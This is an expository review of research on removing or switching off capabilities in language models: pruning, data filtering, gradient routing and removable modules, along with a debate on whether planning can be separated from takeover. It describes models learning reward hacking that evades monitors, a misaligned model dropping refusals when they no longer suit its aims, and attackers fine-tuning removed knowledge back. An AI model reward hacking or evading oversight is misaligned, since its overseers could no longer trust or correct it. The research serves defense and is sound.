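Some abilities could be removed more selectively than others. Pruning at most 0.001 percent of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers and left most other abilities largely intact. But when Orgad and colleagues pruned weights to remove factual knowledge, the model's unrelated ability to write harmful answers declined roughly in step with its knowledge. Among four Qwen models of different sizes, the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, showed no separation between harmful answers and general ability, and the two largest showed the most.

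Weights that supported writing malware also supported hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so pruning them reduced all three. This is useful for removing every kind of harmful answer, but an administrator at a security company would have trouble letting the model write test malware while blocking the other two.

*SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) weakens an ability without assuming that it belongs to particular parts of a network. The method adds small corrections to weights in several places and trains those corrections until the model has trouble telling right answers from wrong ones on one kind of task. A penalty during training discourages any effect on ordinary text. The main test used a model with about a billion weights and weakened, one at a time, translation, common sense, moral reasoning, reasoning by analogy and working out who receives something in a sentence. Accuracy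 fell by between 20 and 43 percentage points.

The model was then tested on 24 kinds of task, from summarizing to arithmetic, to see what else it had lost. Its average score was 0.50 before the change and between 0.47 and 0.50 after it. Some older methods did far more damage. One lowered accuracy on the who-receives-what task by 38 points but also cut the average score from 0.50 to 0.04.

SCALPEL's result is encouraging, but it is an average over 24 tasks, and a 20-point drop in accuracy on one task would lower that average by less than one point. Fu and colleagues also found that related abilities needed similar corrections, which suggests that the losses would be greatest in abilities closely related to the target. The method also only weakened the abilities it targeted, and an administrator would not consider a permission revoked if it still worked most of the time.

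### A theorem about what a representation leaks

Some researchers hoped to apply least privilege to a network's internal signals. Someone who doesn't want to send a photo to a face-recognition service could instead send a representation of it, the numbers that a layer of a network computes from the photo. Ideally, these numbers would contain only what the service needs. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) defines this goal precisely and proves that achieving it is impossible under common conditions.

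Let $X$ be the photo, $Z$ the representation and $Y$ the answer that the service should give, such as whether the person is smiling. The usefulness of $Z$ is the factor by which it improves the best guess of $Y$, on a logarithmic scale:

$$U = \log_2 \frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } Y \text{ from } Z]}{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } Y \text{ without } Z]}$$

If half the people in the photos are smiling and $Z$ allows 80 percent correct guesses, then $U = \log_2 1.6$, or about 0.68.

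A "privilege" in this setting is the ability to learn some attribute $S$ of the photo, such as the person's age. The service will learn $Y$ in any case, so the fair comparison is with what $Y$ already reveals. A representation satisfies least privilege with an allowance of $\gamma$ if, for every possible attribute $S$,

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } S \text{ from } Z \text{ and } Y]}{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } S \text{ from } Y]} \leq 2^{\gamma}$$

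The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible photos and answers, and that every answer has some chance of being right for every photo. Under those assumptions, no representation can satisfy least privilege with an allowance of $\gamma$ and also have a usefulness greater than $\gamma$. In the smiling example, some attribute must become at least about 1.6 times easier to guess than it would be from the answer alone. With an allowance of zero, only constant or random representations qualify, and these are useless.

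A useful representation has to distinguish some photos from others. If the answer never rules out any photo completely, the service can learn something from those distinctions that it couldn't learn from the answer alone, and one can always define an attribute that captures this extra information.

The assumption about answers is reasonable for labels that are subjective or that people sometimes get wrong. It fails when the photo fully determines the answer. The user can then send the answer itself as the representation, which leaks nothing further. Stadler and colleagues also note that the trade-off might be milder if the rule covered a narrower class of attributes rather than every conceivable one.

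Experiments on about 13,000 photos of faces with 12 attributes tested the theorem, using each attribute in turn as the task. Every time, the representation improved predictions of at least one other attribute more than it improved predictions of the task attribute. When the network was trained to hide the attribute that leaked most, another one leaked instead.

The theorem applies when wanted and unwanted information are stored in the same representation. It limits what can be hidden from an observer who reads that representation, and does not directly concern what a model can do. It therefore does not imply that a model that writes good programs must also understand viruses. It also guarantees only that some information leaks, and that information may be harmless.

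### Shared learning

The best AI systems for programming can also answer questions about Roman history and cooking recipes. This may be for convenience, since one general model can serve many customers. Another possible reason, which Michaud and colleagues explored, is that a network may be able to learn some skills only after learning others.

The test used an artificial task. The network receives a row of 64 ones and zeros, together with four switches. Each switch stands for four positions in the row, and the network has to learn which ones. If only one switch is on, the network must work out whether the number of ones in its four positions is odd or even. If all four switches are on, it must do this for all 16 positions together.

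Forty networks were trained on the four simple tasks along with the combined one, and 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples. Most of these needed fewer than 200 million. Another forty networks were trained only on the combined task, and none learned it.

A likely explanation is that the simple tasks provide steps toward the combined one. Write $p_1$ to $p_4$ for the answers to the four simple tasks, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. A network that can already compute these answers in one layer only has to combine them in the next:

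$$y = p_1 \oplus p_2 \oplus p_3 \oplus p_4$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values it joins is 1. Without the simple tasks, the network has to find the right 16 positions all at once, and getting some of them right gives no hint about the others. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. In line with this explanation, networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) learned the combined task much faster than networks with one.

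Least privilege is hard to apply to a model because the model keeps the simple skills it learned on the way to a combined one. In the airline's table, an employee could have permission to print the passenger list without permission to make bookings. A developer who wanted a model to have only the combined skill would have to teach it the simple skills too, then find a way to remove them without damaging the combined skill, which depends on them.

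It isn't clear how common this is outside the laboratory. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and they point out that developers do train some narrow systems on narrow data. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't first need to be trained on a large body of general text.

Real language models provide better evidence that training on one subject can change behavior in others. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, a model that learns to give harmful advice in one field begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Orgad and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. In some runs, they first pruned a small set of weights they had linked to the effect. Those models still learned to give the bad advice, but the bad behavior spread less to other subjects. In most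 cases, pruning weights identified using one field also limited the spread from another.

The experiment showed the spread of a tendency rather than a skill, so it is only indirect evidence about abilities. It still suggests that shared learning sometimes depends on shared storage, and that a developer can weaken the link by finding the right weights before training starts.

### Shared use

Even if a developer could store every ability in its own weights and teach each one separately, some abilities would still have both helpful and harmful uses. A model does much the same work to find a flaw in a program whether its user wants to fix the flaw or use it to break in, and the difference lies mostly in what somebody does with the answer.

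An access table lists the objects that each permission covers, so it can allow changes to bookings and forbid the same changes to payroll records. A model's abilities come with no such list, so a model that can look for flaws in one program can look for them in any program it reads.

Stadler and colleagues describe a similar limit for information. In their photo collection, women were more likely than men to be labeled "attractive". A service that receives only this label for a face therefore also receives some information about the person's gender. They call this fundamental leakage. No improvement to the representation can prevent it, because the label itself is correlated with gender.

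Training can sometimes separate two uses of the same knowledge. After Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights their models used to answer harmful requests, the models could still recognize such requests and explain the dangers. The knowledge stayed in the models, and a little fine-tuning largely restored the harmful answers. Still, writing malware and explaining why it is dangerous evidently relied on partly different weights.

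That separation seems to come from safety training. In the version of Llama-3.1-8B without safety training, pruning could remove 47.5 percent of the harmful output before accuracy on trivia questions fell by more than five percentage points. In the version with it, pruning could remove 92.2 percent before accuracy fell by that much. People had sorted requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and training appears to have built part of that division into the weights.

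The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests was unclear where the two resembled each other. The same model refused 2.3 percent of harmless questions about financial advice before pruning and 70.1 percent afterwards. Two Qwen models still answered most of these questions after pruning, though they often apologized first. If a request gives no sign of its purpose, as when someone asks for the flaws in a program, safety training cannot separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

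### Whether the needed thinking is the dangerous thinking

In his 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind about planning. As Shah (2022) summarizes it, the argument starts from the premise that people will keep improving AI until it either destroys the world or allows someone to perform a pivotal act in time. The world is too complicated for a rulebook of manageable size to list the right action at every step of such an act. The AI therefore has to search, which means predicting the results of different actions and choosing one that leads to the desired result.

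The same search would work for other results. Yudkowsky compares this to an AI that only ever drives red cars. It may never need to drive a blue car, but it could as soon as anything directed it to. Scientific research raises the problem early because designing an experiment is already a form of planning. The AI has to look for a setup whose results will tell two hypotheses apart. Yudkowsky thinks that people who don't see what science and taking over the world have in common will overestimate how far they can develop an AI's ability at one without getting the other.

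Some of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from humans. Our ancestors needed to make stone axes and deal with one another, and they passed on brains that can also prove theorems and design cars. The brain has an area for vision but none for car design. He also points to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which generalized more widely, and with a simpler design, than he had argued for in an earlier debate.

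In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo draws the opposite lesson from the history of AI. Programs succeeded at chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and predicting protein shapes while being far less general than people had expected would be necessary. In 2021 he expected this pattern to continue until AI was better than people at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research.

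Ngo also interprets the human evidence differently from Yudkowsky. He argues that people combine understanding with a drive for power because they evolved in harsh surroundings and in societies that rewarded power. A network trained on mathematics has much less reason to acquire that drive. Ngo also doubts that people owe their success to a fundamentally new way of thinking, because human brains are very similar to those of chimpanzees and the two species separated fairly recently. He gives more weight to culture, which let people build on earlier discoveries and favored those who could learn useful skills. If he is right, general intelligence doesn't carry over to new tasks as readily as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

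Ngo's view supports the case for bounded AI. He suggested training an AI on experiments that last hours or days. The AI might reason very well over that period but lose track of what it was doing over a month, because its training never rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky counts such limits among the obvious ways to reduce the danger, but he doesn't think they would make the AI safe, even combined. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 word fragments but could handle passages of about 4,000.

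Ngo gave GPT-3 as an example of a system that could reason but not pursue a goal for long. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This doesn't settle whether the two abilities can be separated, because developers deliberately trained models to do long tasks, and Ngo proposed avoiding that kind of training.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed an AI that only describes the best plan for a hypothetical situation. Ngo considers this different from an AI that chooses its words to achieve something. Yudkowsky thinks the difference is small, since anyone could turn the planner into an agent by adding a switch that connects its output to a motor.

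Ngo and Yudkowsky come closer to agreement on bounded training. Ngo thinks most of the risk of catastrophe comes from open-ended reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error with no narrow task to confine it. In his comments on Ngo's document, Yudkowsky agreed with one reading of the proposals for safer training but credited the benefit entirely to the limits on the tasks. He gave little or no credit to the human feedback that Ngo also wanted.

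Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a bounded AI could do enough. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ends. He was less comfortable with an AI that could design molecular machinery, and he thought it was no coincidence that only the second ability offers a route to a pivotal act. Both men expected AI to become very good at mathematics, so its success there can't settle the disagreement.

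Yudkowsky once guessed that the first workable solution, if there is one, would be 98 percent keeping the AI away from dangerous topics that it doesn't absolutely need. The other 2 percent would be letting it think about a dangerous topic while asking it not to come up with a strategy there that kills everyone. Least privilege could help with the 98 percent, but it would still let the AI think about any dangerous topic its job requires.

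## Training a model so that an ability can be switched off

A model's refusal of a dangerous request is learned behavior, stored in the same weights as the knowledge it protects. Anyone who can retrain the weights can also retrain the refusal, and an unusual prompt may get past it without any retraining. This arrangement breaks a rule of computer security that the programs a reference monitor checks must be unable to alter it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in a footnote to their 1975 paper that a mechanism people can deliberately bypass may still prevent mistakes but has little value as protection.

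Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that the company's refusal training and the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs both leave dangerous knowledge in the model. A classifier is at least separate software that the model can't alter. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifier.

Developers can instead leave out the weights that would hold the knowledge, so no prompt can activate them. This also offers some protection against a misaligned model. Such a model might stop refusing whenever refusing no longer suits its aims, but it would have to learn the missing subject before it could use it.

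### Leaving material out of training

Data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the training text, is the simplest way to produce such a gap. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to compile a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 documents. The strictest filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the total. A milder filter used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that would otherwise have been discarded.

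They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads (unrelated to capability tokens). They tested the models' knowledge with a public set of four-option questions on subjects such as modifying viruses. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original questions, so they also used a version that prevents such shortcuts. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The models showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

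The researchers also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had typically failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best of those safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text weakened a safeguard added after training, but it didn't restore any of the biology missing from the filtered models.

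Running 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker could afford more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The fairly harmless stand-in documents and questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce.

Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information that someone else supplied. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well because they could still understand and apply a technical passage, even though they lacked the facts themselves. Adding a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous subjects stopped the models from using the supplied passage, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

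Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. A news article may contain one medical sentence, and discarding the whole article wastes the rest. They trained a classifier to mark tokens as medical using the words on both sides, because "virus" may refer to an infection or to software. They then either kept the marked tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to learn much about those subjects.

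In the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with the tokens blanked out predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The model trained with document filtering did about as well as an ordinary model trained with one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on multiple-choice medical exams and answered open questions with sentences such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". It lost a little knowledge of biology and no measurable knowledge of more distant subjects.

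Filtering may also make refusals easier to teach. After the same refusal training, the model trained with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford suggest the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. By contrast, the model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

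A few classifier mistakes can make filtering much less effective, as Rathi and Radford found when they deliberately added wrong labels. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical, but the model then gets worse at everything else.

The removed documents can also serve as negative examples. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered text and, after every 50 steps, took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents the filter had removed. That step made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how much medical text an attacker would need for fine-tuning before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion weights, the results were:

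| Protection | Medical text needed to catch up (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 |

Suppression raised the amount of text an attacker needed twentyfold, from a hundred thousand tokens, roughly one novel, to two million. Both amounts are tiny beside the 305 million tokens that the models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood, partly because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, while answering specialist questions requires particular facts. On medical questions, suppression lost its advantage over token filtering by the end of Glarou and Jaggi's longest attack.

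Filtering also produces a single model with a fixed set of gaps. A developer that wants to offer virology to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else has to train two models. Covering every combination of four such subjects would take $2^4 = 16$ training runs, which no developer would do for a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable of its time).

### Choosing where a model learns

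Gradient routing avoids repeated training runs because one model can learn every subject while keeping each in its own weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiplied the weight updates during training by a mask that depends on the text. Where the mask is zero, that part of the network doesn't learn from the text but still helps predict it.

In one test, researchers trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and treated any story that mentioned forests or trees as forbidden. They added extra neurons, steered learning from the forbidden stories into them, and deleted them after training. They then fine-tuned the model very briefly on permitted stories to repair the damage from the deletion. When only some of the forbidden stories were labeled, this method removed the topic better than filtering the labeled stories out of the training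 data.

An effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption explains that result, which seems odd because filtering never shows the model the labeled stories. In a larger model, they steered learning about the word "California" into one of the numbers that pass between layers. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number, though the researchers hadn't steered them there. Once part of a network handles a subject, it probably also handles related unlabeled text, so the other weights learn less from that text. A filter lets unlabeled text through, and the whole model learns from it.

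### GRAM

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., July 2026) applied the idea to several subjects at once. AE Studio developed the paper's method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), with Anthropic. A GRAM model has a core, which holds general knowledge, and one small auxiliary module for each restricted subject.

The modules are extra neurons. Language models contain layers that carry information between words, alternating with layers that process each word separately. GRAM widens the second kind. The neurons' contributions to the output of such a layer simply add up, so a layer with four modules computes, in simplified form,

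$$y = A_0\,\sigma(B_0 x) + \sum_{k=1}^{4} m_k\,A_k\,\sigma(B_k x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers entering the layer and $y$ is the list leaving it. $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the core's weights, and $A_k$ and $B_k$ are those of module $k$. The function $\sigma$ sets how strongly each neuron responds, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. The switch $m_k$ is 1 if module $k$ is on and 0 if it is off.

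When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, but the module's weights change more often than the core's. Virology knowledge therefore collects in the module instead of spreading through the network. The developer can choose how often to freeze the core during this training. Freezing it more often gives a cleaner separation, and the strictest setting freezes it completely.

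The researchers train the core on general text, and occasionally turn on a random module while doing so. They do this because switching off a module changes the numbers that every later layer receives, so the core has to work well both with and without it.

After training, the developer sets $m_k$ to 0 or deletes the module's weights, which is a form of ablation. Nothing else in the model needs to change. The developer can keep a module in the copy used by a vetted laboratory and remove it from the copy that serves everyone else.

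### Measuring what a switch removes

Roland and colleagues needed a measure of how much a model loses when a module is off. A rise in prediction error is hard to interpret by itself, so they converted it into training time. The *compute ratio* compares a model with a baseline trained on all the text:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training after which the baseline had the same error}}{\text{the baseline's full training}}$$

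Suppose the baseline trains on 16 billion tokens and reaches an error of 2.8 on virology text after the first 4 billion. If a GRAM model with its virology module off also has an error of 2.8 on that text, its compute ratio is $4/16 = 0.25$, which means it predicts virology text as well as the baseline did a quarter of the way through training. A developer wants a ratio near 1 for everything the model should keep and a low ratio for everything it should lose.

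The ratio won't fall to zero, because grammar and general science also help a model predict virology papers. The ratio can also exaggerate how much ability a model has lost. Prediction error falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a model with a ratio of 0.5 may be only slightly worse than the baseline.

The first experiment trained a model with 26 million weights on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four of the topics, one of which might be "Aliens", had modules, and stories on the other 44 trained the core. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five models trained separately on filtered data. The data for one model included none of the four topics, and the data for each of the others included a different one of the four. The single GRAM model almost exactly matched the performance of all five when its modules were switched on or off.

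The second experiment was closer to real use. Its models had 800 million weights and were trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized kind of code. Deleting a module removed the model's ability in that subject nearly as well as filtering did, and performance on general text stayed close to the baseline. On subjects whose modules remained, GRAM did better than the filtered models.

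To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing subjects. GRAM and filtering both resisted well, but the model trained with an unlearning method recovered to near the baseline's level.

In the third experiment, they trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with restricted text equal to 1 percent of the general text. GRAM matched filtering at every size. With the module off, larger models predicted virology text better than smaller ones, but the baseline improved even more with size, so the gap between them grew. Fine-tuning also recovered less of that gap in larger models.

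GRAM used a fifth of the computing power that filtering did, because one training run replaced five. The reduction grows with the number of module combinations a developer wants, since a single run with four modules provides all sixteen.

Another method, LoRA, offers the same saving. Developers train a model on filtered text, freeze it, and then train a separate, small set of removable extra weights on each restricted subject. LoRA performed about as well as GRAM in the main tests, but when the researchers turned on all four sets of LoRA weights at once, the model got worse in every category. The GRAM model predicted virology text as well with all four modules on as with the virology module alone.

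GRAM's other advantage appeared when the researchers hid half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabeled text as general. GRAM kept all its modules on for that text, so the relevant module could learn from it even though nobody had identified the subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* gives these compute ratios:

| Method, with half the labels missing | Restricted subjects, switched off or filtered | General text |
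|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Filtering or LoRA | 0.85 | 0.99 |

GRAM removed more and only slightly reduced general performance. But a figure of 0.60 means that, with its modules deleted, the model still predicted restricted text as well as the baseline did 60 percent of the way through training. That is too well for an administrator to consider the permission revoked. The missing labels were also scattered at random, whereas real mistakes may cluster, as when a classifier misses every virology paper in one language. Roland and colleagues leave that case for future work.

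They also leave open how to train a GRAM model to follow requests (instruction tuning), which every commercial chatbot needs. Anthropic adds that all the results measure next-word prediction, not success at real tasks, and that nobody has tested GRAM at frontier scale. The company has not used it in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Some dangerous abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

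### Other removable parts

GRAM builds partly on selective gradient masking, a method for separating one subject from everything else that *Beyond Data Filtering* introduced in December 2025. The original form of gradient routing blocked signals as they traveled back through the network, which disturbed the training of other weights and still let some forbidden knowledge leak into the protected weights. Selective gradient masking lets the signals through and blocks only the final changes to the protected weights. When the model reads permitted text, the removable weights are set to zero so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

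The main test removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. General learning became about 6 percent slower, and the model relearned biology more slowly than one that had undergone unlearning. Wybitul and colleagues used the same technique to build their models with different amounts of entanglement.

Unlike these methods, which all require training a model from scratch, removable experts (REX) starts from an existing model. It works on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes how Shanghai AI Laboratory applied REX to a model with 35 billion weights to separate dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from general knowledge. In each layer, the method picks 16 of the 256 experts, choosing ones the model uses more for dangerous text than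 for ordinary text. It copies them and reduces the originals to 30 percent of their strength. The copies then learn only from dangerous text and the originals only from ordinary text, so the dangerous knowledge in the originals gradually fades. Finally, the developer deletes the copies.

Moving knowledge out of a finished model was harder than keeping it apart from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tested REX on three models. After the copies were deleted, the rest of the model still retained 30.5 to 36.6 points of the score on the weapons-related biology questions. A round of unlearning removed the remainder. Much of the final result therefore depends on unlearning, a kind of safeguard that fine-tuning has often undone.

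With REX, a developer can keep updating a model by reattaching the removable experts, training the complete model, and deleting the experts again before releasing the public version. New dangerous knowledge should go mostly into the experts, and authorized users can have the complete model. In *Safin-1.5*, the removal survived this kind of further training, while the effect of unlearning alone almost disappeared. But this tests a developer's own updates, and an attacker would fine-tune the public version directly, without reattaching the experts to absorb the new knowledge.

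*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that separates training data by source instead of by subject. A source may be one document or a group of similar ones, and a developer might have to remove it after its owner complains. There may be millions of sources, so giving each its own module would make the model enormous. The method uses a random-number generator to assign each source a pattern of neurons from a shared pool, and can recreate the pattern when needed. Switching off a source's neurons has nearly the same effect as retraining the model without that source.

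Gradient routing can also isolate a behavior. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to earn rewards by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. If developers punish the cheating that a monitor detects, the model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) gives the model two removable sets of weights and steers learning from detected cheating into one of them. During training, the model keeps cheating in ways the monitor can detect, because avoiding detection would not earn it more reward. The developers then delete the set of weights that learned from the detected cheating.

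Across six training environments, this method left less reward hacking than any alternative tested, though it often reduced task performance somewhat. In some cases, the weights that had absorbed one kind of cheating also absorbed other kinds in other environments. Cloud and colleagues had used a similar method in a toy world, where a program learned to walk to diamonds or ghosts. Deleting the part that handled ghosts steered it toward diamonds, even when only 1 percent of the training data had labels.

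### From topics to general skills

A topic such as virology can now work somewhat like a permission. It has a name, a developer can grant or withhold it without retraining the model, and the model can't change the setting as long as it can't alter the software that runs it. A developer could use an ordinary access table to specify which modules to load for each customer. The switches cover only the subjects that developers chose before training. Rauba and colleagues instead adjust the limit for each request by lowering the rank of the model's weight matrices, which reduces the number of independent patterns the matrices can use.

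The evidence comes from small models. The largest GRAM model has 5 billion weights, and the 35-billion-weight model with removable experts also needed unlearning to remove the ability fully. Results at frontier scale are hard to predict because of two opposing trends. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, November 2026) found that as a model improves, the gap that filtering leaves gets wider, but the model also needs less data to close it.

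Researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on text that contained only 3 percent of the usual amount of Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an unfiltered model. When they restored the missing text, the model closed half of this gap with 2.1 percent of the data the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. Roland and colleagues found that larger models recovered less under fine-tuning, but they compared each model with a baseline that also improved with size. Marosi and Antal measured how much training was needed to reach a fixed level of skill.

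Their chess experiments are more relevant to general skills. They trained small models only on games in which no king was ever in check, then gave them positions with a check. Among the legal replies, these models gave the top rank to the move actually played in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for fully trained models. The models had learned most of what makes a good reply to a check from games without any.

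In related experiments, the models saw checks but didn't learn from the replies, and they often chose moves that ignored the check. Once the researchers let the models learn from the replies, the models acquired the skill with less than 1 percent of the data needed from scratch, or 3 to 7.5 percent counting a warm-up. An equally difficult but arbitrary rule took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one, so the models already had most of the skill and weren't simply fast learners. Still, never having learned the skill gave more protection than removing it afterwards. Models that had once had it relearned it with a twentieth to a fifth of the data needed by models that had never learned it.

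The ability to plan would probably be harder to withhold than a reply to check, because every method here needs some way to identify the text or behavior that teaches an ability. Virology papers are easy to recognize, but planning appears in recipes, novels, computer programs and meeting minutes. If developers labeled all of that as planning, the module would learn much of what belongs in the core. If they labeled only the obvious examples, the model would learn to plan from the rest. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a milder version of this problem. Their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, which isn't always the text that makes a model better at medicine.

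O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar boundary. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. Planning resembles these tendencies in that it is learned from documents throughout the training data, though it is neither a tendency nor a fact. None of these experiments tried to separate planning from a model's other abilities.

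Reinforcement learning may be a better place to try. Developers choose the long tasks they train a model on, so they could steer what it learns from them into removable weights, as in the cheating experiments. That might isolate whatever the long tasks add, but the planning the model had already learned from ordinary text would remain in the core.

Removable topics are a useful but partial tool for applying the minimality principle. They could help keep an AI away from dangerous subjects it doesn't need, and Yudkowsky guessed that doing this would be nearly all of a workable solution. The effect may fade if a model can work out the missing knowledge for itself. Under the LessWrong copy of the post by Roland and colleagues, one commenter argued that removal would still help, because the model would first have to take in huge amounts of virology and a developer could watch what it reads. But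 removing topics doesn't prevent Yudkowsky's example of dangerous thinking, which is searching for strategies across every field at once. That kind of search isn't a topic, so a model with its virology module deleted can still do it across its remaining fields.

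## Deciding how much ability a task needs

Removable modules let a developer withhold knowledge of virology from a model, but someone still has to decide which jobs need it. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule is to grant the least set of privileges necessary for a job. This assumes that somebody knows what the job requires and can tell which of two sufficient sets is smaller, and those assumptions sometimes fail even for ordinary permissions.

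### Jobs with more than one smallest grant

Suppose an airline employee has to print the passenger list for flight 12, and the booking system offers two permissions that would allow it. One also lets the employee cancel bookings on that flight, while the other lets them print the lists for every other flight. Neither permission includes everything in the other, so the airline can't choose the smaller one. It has to decide whether it is more worried about canceled bookings or leaked names.

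Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often this happens in real permission tables. Xu calls a set of permissions a grant. If $M(s)$ is the set of operations that permission $s$ allows, then a grant $F$ allows

$$A(F) = \bigcup_{s \in F} M(s)$$

The grant is sufficient for a task if $A(F)$ includes every operation in the task. One grant is smaller than another if it allows only some of the operations the other allows. A sufficient grant is minimal if no smaller grant is sufficient. A task can have several minimal grants, each allowing something that the others don't.

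Xu used tables that Microsoft and Google publish for programmers. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the interface programs use to reach email, files and user accounts in Microsoft's services. Xu built tasks by grouping operations on the same kind of resource, then computed every minimal grant for each task. On Graph, 29.8 percent of tasks had several minimal grants when a program acted for an employee, 30.7 percent when it acted on its own behalf, and 33.3 percent when it acted for a private user, though there were only 24 tasks in this last group. On Google, whose permissions are finer, the figure was 3.2 percent. Xu generated these tasks from the tables, so real agents may encounter tasks with several minimal grants more or less often.

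One of the Google tasks is to read basic information about projects in BigQuery, a service for analyzing large datasets. Two permissions are minimal for it. The BigQuery permission allows 286 operations across 10 services, and 144 of them make changes. A general read-only permission allows 565 operations across 27 services, but by Xu's count only 61 make changes. The count relies mainly on the type of web request, which may be why it includes any for a read-only permission. An operator would choose the BigQuery permission if more worried about leaks, or the read-only one if more worried about damage.

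Giving each permission a danger level usually doesn't help rank minimal grants that Xu's order can't rank. Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4, and in the two main modes these ratings tie 67.4 and 74.4 percent of the unranked pairs. A tie can hide a large difference. In one, both permissions have level 4, but one reaches 355 operations and the other 11. Other measures can conflict. Xu compared grants by the number of operations, changes and services, and by whether they reached any administrative functions. For 28.7 percent of the unranked Google pairs, two of these measures ranked the two grants in opposite orders.

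Xu then asked six leading models to choose grants for 285 Graph tasks. Xu gave them unlabeled options, some minimal and some larger, and told them to add as little authority as possible. The models chose a minimal grant 99 percent of the time, which would be nearly perfect on most tests of over-privilege. But they chose the grant with the fewest operations only 74.1 percent of the time. In 22.1 percent of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four measures and better on at least one.

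The models had difficulty partly because they lacked information. In a separate test with only minimal grants, they chose the narrowest 54.6 percent of the time when they saw only the permissions' names, and 79.9 percent when they also saw how many operations each allowed. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, because the choice depends on which risk that person prefers.

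A vendor can also remove the ambiguity by adding a permission that covers only what the competing permissions share. In the airline example, that would be permission only to print the list for flight 12. A developer can't as easily add a narrower version of an ability that a model has already learned.

### Least-privilege language models

Xu's order has no direct counterpart inside a model, because nobody has a table of everything that each of a model's abilities allows it to do. Rauba and colleagues, who presented their least-privilege language models at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, instead create an order by controlling privilege with a single number, $g$. A higher $g$ makes more of the model's internal computation available.

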